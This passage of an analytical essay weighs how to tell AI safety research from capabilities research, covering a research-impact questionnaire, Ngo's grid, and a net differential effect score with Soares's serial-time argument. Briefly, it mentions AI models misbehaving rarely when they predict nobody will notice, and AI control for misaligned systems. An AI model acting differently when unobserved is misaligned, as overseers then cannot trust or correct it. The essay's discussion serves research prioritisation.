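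One of their experiments supports the answer to item 9 well. They trained two models to avoid immoral and power-seeking behaviour, then had them play 30 text-based games that scored immorality, power and how well the models pursued their goals. The smaller model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its game reward barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.4. The larger model also improved on both safety scores, and its reward rose slightly, from 17.7 to 18.8. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both safety and ability, and here safety improved with little change in ability.

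The results on question answering fit less well. Zou and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, choosing answers by reading the models' internal representation of correctness instead of their output. This beat ordinary prompting with the same number of examples on all five tests, which covered science, common sense and reading comprehension. The average gain ranged from 0.8 to 10.8 percentage points across the tests. The models were fixed, as the answer to item 9 says, but users could still get more correct answers from them.

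Some of the methods also change the model itself. In one, the researchers train small extra matrices that they can then merge into the model, so it takes no more compute to run than before. When they used this method to make a model more honest, its accuracy rose on standard science questions as well as on TruthfulQA. They chose the best version of the model by its score on one of the science tests, which may explain part of the rise.

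Question answering is a typical task in capabilities research, so these results are a good reason to tick item 11. The defence would be that the gains came from eliciting abilities the models already had. But the questionnaire has no separate item for elicitation, and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether it counts.

### What self-assessment can reveal

Researchers know things about their own projects that an outsider would probably miss. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in example sheets for five papers, two of which they had helped write. One of those two was Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. In its sheet, they disclosed that the team had modified a popular software library to generate text more efficiently, so that the experiments would run in a reasonable time. Few people would have looked for this capabilities contribution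 in a paper about moral behaviour.

Yet item 12 is unticked on the sheet, although its list of general goals includes efficiency, because the change was minor and similar tools existed. The sheets for an anomaly detection paper and for adversarial training, a defence against deliberately misleading inputs, similarly describe a possible route to better capabilities, then give reasons for leaving the box empty. All three judgements may be right, but an empty box then means that the authors think the effect is small or too remote, and another team might judge differently.

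Researchers can also complete the sheet without measuring anything. Hou and Green (2023) did so for *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, which considers whose values AI should follow, from individuals up to the whole world. They acknowledged that the framework could help people direct AI towards bad ends more comprehensively, but concluded that it does more for safety because spoiler nations already understand its lessons and everyone else needs to catch up. They may be right, but they had no trained model to test, and it is hard to think of a result that would have changed their answer.

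A sheet attached to a paper also records what its authors expected at publication. The Anthropic researchers who studied induction heads could not have reported that their work would help inspire H3, because H3 didn't exist yet. Asking a sceptical outsider to fill in a second sheet would help with bias and inconsistent thresholds, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

### Waiting for more capable systems

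Some researchers argue that they need to advance reasoning or truth-finding abilities themselves because weaker systems don't show the long-term safety problems they want to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already study plenty of important, neglected problems. Capabilities research is not neglected, they say, so safety researchers can let the rest of the field improve AI and then use the results.

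They give a similar answer to research teams that want to build powerful AI first because they trust their own motives. They highly doubt that any team can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, putting more resources into safety research might reduce the risk further.

The history of debate supports both the objection and the reply. Debate needed much larger models than Christiano had expected, so weak systems did hold the research back. But Khan and colleagues could later test debate without first building a more capable language model themselves.

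If a problem appears only in nearly dangerous systems, safety researchers who wait for those systems may have just months to solve it. They also need access, and the few days that some outside testers get before a release would not be long enough for much research. The advice to wait is therefore more convincing if developers give safety researchers early access and slow down when serious problems emerge.

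### Ngo's doubts about classifying by effect

Ngo has two main reasons for doubting that anyone can classify research by its effects. The first is that important research often connects fields in ways that become apparent only as the work proceeds. In *Defining alignment research*, he cites early physicists who studied the motions of the stars and found laws that also govern objects on Earth. He expects major discoveries about neural networks to have many uses too. For instance, a technique for extracting what a model has learned could expose deception, but could also recover knowledge about protein folding from AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

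His second reason is that researchers disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of today's research will seem useless or harmful to them. Yudkowsky sees most existing work that way, while Christiano has defended developing RLHF. Better measurement would not resolve this, because two people could accept every score in a paper and still disagree about whether the safety gain will matter once AI is much more capable.

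He adds that much machine learning research is applications research, which a division into alignment and capabilities leaves out.

### From scaling to agent foundations

Ngo would instead favour research with two traits, the first being a focus on the worst case. Most machine learning researchers try to improve average performance, but alignment researchers worry mainly about rare misbehaviour, especially when a model predicts that nobody will notice. He compares this with computer security, which ordinary software engineers would ideally build in from the start. In practice, security takes different skills and usually gets done only when it is a team's main priority.

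The other trait is a scientific approach, which aims to understand how networks work more than to make them work. Ngo thinks this trait is too broad by itself. He expects most research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training, to be useful mainly for designing better optimisers. He therefore prefers research on a model's cognition, meaning what goes on inside it, to research on its behaviour.

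He borrows this contrast from psychology. In the mid-20th century, behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could study only what people and animals did, not their internal mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that learned responses could not explain how people understand a huge range of new sentences, and field researchers found animal behaviour too sophisticated for Skinner's theory to explain. Ngo thinks most machine learning researchers are still behaviourists. He thinks the core of the alignment problem is that we can't work out a model's motives from its behaviour.

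Combining the two traits gives a grid with three columns, for the average case, the pessimistic case and the worst case, and three rows:

- In engineering, he places scaling (making models and their training runs bigger) under the average case, RLHF under the pessimistic case and adversarial robustness under the worst case.
- In behaviourist science, the order is optimisation science, scalable oversight and AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned.
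- In cognitivist science, it is concept-based interpretability, mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are.

Ngo defines capabilities research as work close to scaling and alignment research as work close to agent foundations. He puts these in opposite corners, with everything else on a spectrum between them. He assigns no numbers, but one could add a point for each step towards the worst case or towards cognitive science. Scaling would then score 0, RLHF 1, scalable oversight 2, mechanistic interpretability 3 and agent foundations 4.

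He admits the placements are subjective. Researchers have done a lot of rigorous science on adversarial robustness, for example, but he counts it as engineering because the best defences still seem hacky to him. Moving it down one row would raise its score from 2 to 3.

Hendrycks and Mazeika would object more to the corner he favours. They criticise attempts to design perfectly safe AI through abstract theory. They argue that researchers can't discard bad ideas quickly without experiments, and that people usually discover the crucial facts about a complex system by working with it. They do think philosophical work can clarify goals and reveal ways AI might fail. But if their criticism is right, some of the research that best fits Ngo's definition of alignment may do little to make AI safer.

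### A reviewer's changes to the axes

A reviewer who broadly agreed with *Defining alignment research* proposed changing both axes. The reviewer would replace the distinction between cognition and behaviour with one between "gears-level" research, which explains an underlying mechanism, and surface-level research. Someone can look inside a network and still do surface-level research, learning only that changing a certain setting improves performance.

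The reviewer would also replace the distinction between worst and average cases with one between robust and fragile methods. A fragile method is good enough if people can survive each failure and correct the system afterwards, but a robust one is necessary if even one failure would be unacceptable. This distinction doesn't require specifying which set of situations the average covers, and it allows for rare failures with a systematic cause.

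Two further axes are the human side of alignment and the precision of the work. People are often confused about their own preferences, so the reviewer wants research that explains people as well as AI, ideally with one theory of agents for both. Precise, mathematical claims are better than vague ones, but precision is not enough. Scaling laws, for example, can precisely predict how performance improves as models grow without explaining why.

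The reviewer accepts that most of these qualities help capabilities too. The case for them is that surface-level, fragile work is often enough to make AI more capable but probably not enough to align it. This suggests that alignment needs deeper research, but it doesn't show that deeper research has smaller side effects.

### Adversarial training under both proposals

In adversarial training, developers train a network on inputs altered to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika rate an influential paper on the method favourably in their sheet. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive, so it improves safety without improving capabilities. They tick item 8 because the cost discourages developers from using it. They note that adversarial training has improved some language models, but treat this as a one-off with little room for further gains.

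On Ngo's grid, the same work is only halfway between capabilities and alignment. It addresses the worst case, but it is engineering, and it can make a network harder to fool without explaining why the network was fooled.

The two proposals would therefore lead funders to favor different research. A funder who followed Hendrycks and Mazeika would see adversarial training as clear safety work. A funder who followed Ngo might prefer a study of why networks are easy to fool, even if its findings also helped people design more accurate networks. The honesty training by Zou and colleagues would also score 2 on the grid, if we count it as concept-based interpretability. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks and honesty training raised it, but this doesn't affect their place on the grid.

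### The predictions behind the grid

People can use Ngo's grid without predicting the effects of each project only because Ngo has already predicted the effects of whole kinds of research. He ranks work on optimisers low because he expects it to produce better optimisers, and work on cognition high because he expects it to lead to principles that will still hold for very intelligent agents.

Making such predictions once for a whole category lets people debate a few general claims publicly, and lets researchers place a project on the grid before they have any results. It also gives researchers less opportunity to claim that their own work is an exception, although they could still argue about which cell it belongs in.

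But an error then affects a whole category, and the grid is a poor guide to side effects on capabilities. Mechanistic interpretability is close to the alignment corner, yet it helped inspire a new architecture. Agent foundations research is in the corner Ngo uses to define alignment research, but he notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its work in this area secret because it thought the work might advance capabilities.

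Classifying projects by the researchers' main goal would require no prediction. But it would count training a frontier model as alignment research if the team did it to study the model's alignment, and would exclude work explaining how neural networks work if the researcher did it out of curiosity.

Ngo's point about disagreement also applies to his own grid. Someone who thinks RLHF and steady improvement will probably be enough has little reason to rank agent foundations above scalable oversight. The ranking makes sense to people who already believe the main danger comes from rare failures and hidden motives, and they were the most likely to agree with Ngo about which research was valuable before he drew the grid.

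## Scoring research by its net differential effect

Ngo's grid ranks kinds of research, so a funder can't use it to judge whether a particular project is worth its side effects. A score for a project's net differential effect would compare how much sooner the project makes AI safe with how much sooner it makes AI dangerous. The idea developed from an older proposal about technology in general.

### From whole technologies to single projects

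In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential. Governments and funders may still be able to change how fast and in what order technologies arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines and diagnostic tests and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

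The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people eventually invent them all. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, which would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Similarly, quantum computers may one day break nearly all the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are trying to get resistant systems in place first.

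*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea for governments, companies and research funders, and distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, which in AI could mean training a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks. A defensive technology protects people without modifying the risky one, for example by fixing the software a model could attack. A substitute provides the same benefits with less danger, as a narrow tool might where a general agent isn't needed. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues also saw merit in counting methods and ways of designing institutions as technologies, which would bring most safety research under the principle.

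The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible. They present the approach as a way to generate options for broader consideration. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version, renames the approach but keeps this modest aim. Scoring a single project numerically is more ambitious than anything they propose.

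### A simple score

Let *a* be the number of months by which a project brings forward the safety results people need, and *b* the number of months by which it brings forward dangerous capabilities. Let *q* be the part of this that would not have happened anyway. Then

score = q × (a − b)

A project that advances both equally scores zero, which matches Bostrom's view that developments helping attackers and defenders equally are usually neutral for security.

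A hypothetical project with a = 3, b = 2 and q = 0.5 scores +0.5, a net gain of half a month for safety. If q were 0.1 or 0.9, the score would be +0.1 or +0.9. As in the dispute over RLHF, whether someone else would have done the work affects only the size of the net effect, provided the answer is the same for both effects.

It may not be the same, because other people might have found the safety result soon but taken much longer to find the capability gain, or the reverse. The score then needs a separate q for each:

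score = (q for safety × a) − (q for capability × b)

| q for safety | q for capability | Score with a = 3 and b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | +1.2 |

The project is the same in every row. Its score is positive only if the q for safety is more than two-thirds of the q for capability, so a fairly small disagreement about what others would have done can change the sign of the score.

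Either of the last two rows is defensible. Many more people work on capabilities than on safety, so somebody else would probably have found the capability gain, which favours the last row. But if several safety teams were already close to the safety result, and the project removed an obstacle that no capabilities team was working on, the middle row would be more accurate. The relative size of the two fields isn't enough to decide between them for a particular project.

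### Soares's serial-time argument

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares rejects the common defence that a project advances alignment more than capabilities. He argues that most such projects do more harm than good because they use up time that alignment research needs.

He illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. This part takes 180 researchers five years, but it takes ten years with 1,800 researchers if only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chunks that different people can work on at the same time, but each chunk takes at least 25 years, however many researchers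 join in.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away and 40 people are doing the alignment work. One person works on each of the four long chunks, and the other 36 work on the rest. They'll finish everything in exactly 25 years. Then a project instantly completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer.

| | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work finished | Year 25 | At once |
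| Serial work finished | Year 25 | Year 25 |
| AGI arrives | Year 26 | Year 24 |
| Time to spare | 1 year | −1 year |

The project has done 22.5 years' worth of the whole field's work, or 270 months, at a loss of 24 months. If we measure *a* by the amount of work done, the project scores +246 with q at 1. But the last safety result still arrives in year 25, so if we measure *a* by when the safety work is complete, *a* is zero and the score is −24.

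So *a* has to measure how much sooner people finish the longest unavoidable sequence of work, which project managers call the critical path. Saving time elsewhere only means some researchers finish early and wait.

A funder can't add up projects' separate scores to get the value of a portfolio, and has to estimate what the projects achieve together. If a project shortens one of the four long chunks by three years, the other three still take 25 years, and *a* is again zero. But once the parallel work is done, four projects that each shorten a different chunk by three years would together finish the whole programme three years sooner, even though each would score zero on safety by itself.

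The critical path also depends on the number of researchers. With 30 researchers on the parallel work instead of 36, that part would take 30 years and become the bottleneck. The same project would then bring the finish forward from year 30 to year 25, for a score of 60 − 24 = +36. Safety would still be a year late, compared with four years late without the project.

Wen and colleagues describe a bottleneck of this second kind, saying that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Soares doubts that extra researchers help as much as this suggests, because talented newcomers tend to start their own directions instead of speeding up existing ones. Both could be right about different parts of the field, and whether a project's score is positive or negative may depend on which part is slowing the rest.

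Soares thinks the serial part consists mostly of finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He compares it with general relativity and with Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to work alone for years. He also argues that fields build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation knows those ideas well enough to replace them. If alignment has to go through that cycle three times, a rush of funding and talent in the final five years won't be enough. Observing how current models behave is at the other extreme, since thousands of people can do it at once.

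For this reason he is more favourable towards some theoretical work, such as agent foundations, even when it might advance capabilities. He adds that people doing this work are less likely to publish record-breaking machine learning results, and that most machine learning researchers would be slower to pick up a breakthrough from it.

The model shows that work can advance alignment more than capabilities, by a measure that sounds sensible, and still do harm. It doesn't show how often this happens. Soares chose the 25-year figure as an illustration, and his evidence that alignment has a long serial part comes from a few episodes in mathematics and physics.

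### Replies to Soares

One commenter asked whether building AGI has a critical path too. If it does, *b* needs the same correction as *a*, and a project that speeds up only the parallel part of capabilities research might not bring AGI closer. The commenter suspected Soares would answer that building AGI takes little or no serial work beyond what people have already done, so nearly any extra effort speeds it up. Another commenter thought the capabilities work affecting timelines was almost entirely scaling, in which case *b* would be close to zero for most interpretability research. Both commenters accept Soares's way of measuring but dispute the values he would use.

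Another reply argues that alignment need not be complete before AGI arrives. Researchers might develop a craft of alignment that works for current systems, use those systems to help align slightly stronger ones, and so on. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". Under this approach, the longest sequence is only the work needed for the next generation of systems, so parallel work counts for much more. But safety has to stay ahead at every step. The commenter expected that in practice developers would have to agree not to build systems they couldn't yet align, and that AI would take at least several years to go from ordinary human ability to the level of a great scientist.

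Some serial work may need more capable systems before it can start. A commenter gave the example of image recognition, where people can make little sense of the patterns that small networks learn from handwritten digits but can understand most of those that larger networks learn from photographs. If interpretability requires a lot of serial work that can't seriously begin without a good enough model, a capability gain could shorten the critical path. One would still have to compare the serial time gained with the serial time used up.

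Another commenter thought effects on timelines often mattered less than other effects, such as those on the attitudes of people developing AI. The commenter cared more about the time between when people understand roughly what AGI will look like and when AI far beyond human ability arrives, and guessed that each doubling of that time could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Keeping deployed systems close to the limit of what's possible might lengthen it. Others didn't see why capabilities work would delay the end of this period more than the beginning, and one expected people to build superintelligence before they understood it. The score omits all of this because *a* and *b* measure only when things happen.

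Some also objected on practical grounds that nobody knows in advance which work is serial. They argued that parallel research may be how people find the bottleneck, and that large numbers of engineers have often made rapid progress together, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Once someone has worked out what a solution would involve, even in principle, many engineers could help build it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* accepts Soares's bottleneck but treats it as something researchers could change, and calls for techniques to divide up even deep theoretical work.

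AI researchers may turn out to be such a technique. Kwa, one of the main researchers behind METR's time horizons, explains in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that time horizons measure how much serial human labour an AI system can replace, and that AI is usually much faster than people at the tasks it solves. If AI did half of each 25-year chunk of safety work five times as fast, the chunk would take 12.5 + 2.5 = 15 years. However, if the same systems doubled the speed of capabilities research, AGI would arrive in 13 years instead of 26, and the safety work would finish two years too late.

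It's also unclear whether AI can help with the conceptual half. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate much like ordinary science, than about conceptual research, which they can mostly evaluate only by thinking about it. But it expects automated empirical researchers to help a great deal with automating the rest. If so, some of the work Soares treats as parallel would shorten the serial part, and *a* would be above zero for that work. If correct, this is the most important reply, because it depends on something researchers can test within a few years.

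### Who receives the result

Bostrom thought balanced developments are neutral, except that they can be an advantage when a responsible country makes them, because they increase its lead over potential enemies. The researcher Andrew Critch goes much further and argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself. Whether it helps depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

Critch gives examples from research that most people would call safety work. An AI system that reliably does what its user intends can help that user write code for an unsafe one. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building, which lets them build it faster. A truthful system will answer truthfully when someone asks how to build something dangerous. Critch thinks advances in safety and alignment almost always speed up AI, because companies immediately use them to improve their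 products and internal tools.

He also rejects the assumption that speeding up AI is always bad. If AGI arrives late, it may be able to suddenly take over a huge stock of computing power, so an earlier arrival could sometimes be safer. Subtracting *b* would then be a mistake. He was also glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped people face what was coming. The formula always counts earlier capabilities as a harm, so anyone using the score has to decide whether that is true in their case.

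It follows that a project has no single score before someone decides what to do with the result. Here are invented figures for one finding, in months, with the two values of q already included:

| Choice | Safety gain | Capability gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Publish after a year | 2.5 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Share with a few safety teams | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

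Sharing the finding privately scores highest if nobody leaks it. If a leak would have the same effect as publishing at once, and its probability is p, the expected score for sharing is 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. If a leak is more than 50% likely, publishing after a year scores higher. A delay lets safety teams use the result first. Other people may also discover it independently in the meantime, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit of publishing it.

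These decisions are especially prone to error when many people can make them separately. Sandberg discusses the unilateralist's curse, which applies when one person's action can affect everyone. Suppose ten teams have the same harmful result, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If six of the ten had to agree before anyone could publish, the chance of a mistake would be about one in 7,000. Real teams tend to share blind spots, so a vote would help less than this calculation suggests, but pooling their estimates would still be better than leaving the decision to the most optimistic team.

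The same reasoning also favours beneficial projects. A good safety project can start once one funder recognises its value, even if others don't.

Experts can also miss the value of a result altogether. In the 1960s the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in the stealth bomber project. If the work had been scored at the time, *b* would have been near zero.

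Soares advises caution about publishing research, whether conventional or unusual. Conventional work is more likely to speed up AI, but only slightly, since others would soon have had the same idea. Unusual work probably won't speed up AI, but if it does, the effect could be large. A 50% chance of bringing AGI forward by one month and a 2% chance of bringing it forward by two years are about equally bad on average, but people filling in a form would be more likely to overlook the 2% chance.

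### Who could estimate the numbers

Capabilities researchers at the leading companies are best placed to estimate *b*, because they know which obstacles are slowing them down and whether they were about to remove those obstacles anyway, but they have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Safety researchers know more about *a*, but most believe in the approach they work on. Outside evaluators would be more independent but less well informed.

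Records could improve the estimate of *q* more than any other estimate. A company could log the date of each internal finding and later check when someone outside published an equivalent. If outsiders matched most safety findings within six months and most capability findings only after two years, the company would have evidence for using different values of *q* for the two kinds of finding. The log would have to include unpublished findings, because publishing a finding changes what everyone else does. Few companies would want to show such a log to outsiders, but an auditor could report averages from it.

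Better records would help less with estimating *a*, because that requires a view on what safety needs. Soares would give zero to a project that someone else thinks saves three months. The available measurements may also favour one side of that dispute. Anthropic notes that many alignment failures already have public benchmarks, unlike problems such as scalable oversight, where success is hard to judge. If a scoring system relied on benchmarks, the easiest work to credit would be the kind that many people can do in parallel.

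Sandberg thinks people can best foresee a technology's effects when its danger comes from its defining features, it improves in small steps, or it spreads slowly. They do worse with general-purpose technologies and with effects several steps removed. By these standards, a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons would be fairly easy to score, while a new insight into how networks reason, the kind of work people argue about most, would be very hard to score.

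Christiano and his critic differed by a factor of between 2 and 16 in their estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up powerful AI, even though they were discussing a famous event that had already happened. Estimates for an unfinished project would probably differ more.

People may disagree about whether a technology's net effect is positive or negative. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen describes hearing some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. A missile shield protects a country, but it may make that country more willing to strike first. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence as a technology worth promoting, partly because it would shorten the dangerous period in the development of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, although he has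 come to think it plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies will be essential. He wants people from different backgrounds to evaluate such work independently and regularly, and he wonders whether prediction markets could help.

No company or major funder appears to have published such scores for its research portfolio in 2025 or 2026. The published figures cover things that are easier to measure, namely the share of Anthropic's compute used for safety and, in the metrics from Chan and colleagues, how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research respectively. Cotra's survey about Open Philanthropy's benchmark programme came closer to judging net effect, but it covered only whether people were in favour, without estimating the effect on safety or capabilities in months.

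### Ranges and rankings

A single score hides most of this uncertainty. Suppose evaluators can only narrow *a* to between 1 and 5 months, *b* to between 0.5 and 4 months, and each q to between 0.2 and 0.8. The score could then be anywhere from −3.0 (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4) to +3.9 (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 0.5). Publishing that range would be honest but wouldn't help a funder decide.

Rankings can be more stable because some errors affect every project in the same way. Take two invented projects with equal q, which can therefore be left out. Project X has a = 3 and b = 2, and Project Y has a = 2 and b = 0.2. An evaluator may be wrong about how easily safety research speeds up capabilities in general, so that every value of *b* should be half or double the estimate:

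| | *b* halved | *b* as estimated | *b* doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Project Y | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

X's score changes sign, but Y is ahead in two of the three columns and nearly tied in the other. A funder who can fund only one project could choose Y without knowing how large the capability effects are. The ranking would be less stable if evaluators disagreed about the critical path, because a different judgment about it could reduce one project's *a* to zero and leave the other's unchanged. A ranking also can't show whether the best project is worth doing.

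For a project near the boundary, it may be more useful to report what would reverse the verdict. In the original example, evaluators could write that the project is worth doing unless its capability gain is more than 1.5 times as likely as its safety gain to depend on the project. People who disagree about the score can then see which fact they disagree about, and someone may be able to check it.

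### How researchers could game it

Once funding depends on the score, *q* is the easiest number to manipulate. A team can argue that nobody else would have produced its safety result and that someone would soon have found the capability gain anyway. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, a *q* of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for capabilities gives a score of +2.0, compared with +0.5 when both are 0.5. Evaluators could require the same *q* for both results unless the team has specific evidence for a difference.

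Teams could also split a project in two. Suppose the safety paper has a = 3 and b = 0.2, and its software, released separately as a research tool, has a = 0 and b = 1.8. If the funder scores only the paper, its value before applying q is 2.8, instead of 1 for the whole project. Scoring the whole programme, including code and models, would prevent this and would also better handle projects that are useful only in combination.

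A team can also make its result seem to be on the critical path by saying that everyone else is waiting for it, and the team may well believe this. An evaluator could ask the team what other researchers would do sooner if they had the result, and then check with those researchers.

The team also controls publication. It can win funding with a score that assumes private sharing, then publish everything because a conference paper helps its members' careers. To prevent this, the funder would need to make the release plan part of the grant and rescore the project before the team changes that plan.

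Outside forecasters could estimate the numbers for a reward, but a prediction market needs a question with an observable answer, and nobody can observe when AGI would have arrived without a particular project. Organisers could use narrower questions, such as whether at least two companies will use the method to train a general-purpose model within a year. Those questions would reveal some of the capability gains that a team had played down. They would help less with estimating *a*, since wide use of a safety method doesn't show that it removed the obstacle holding up everything else.
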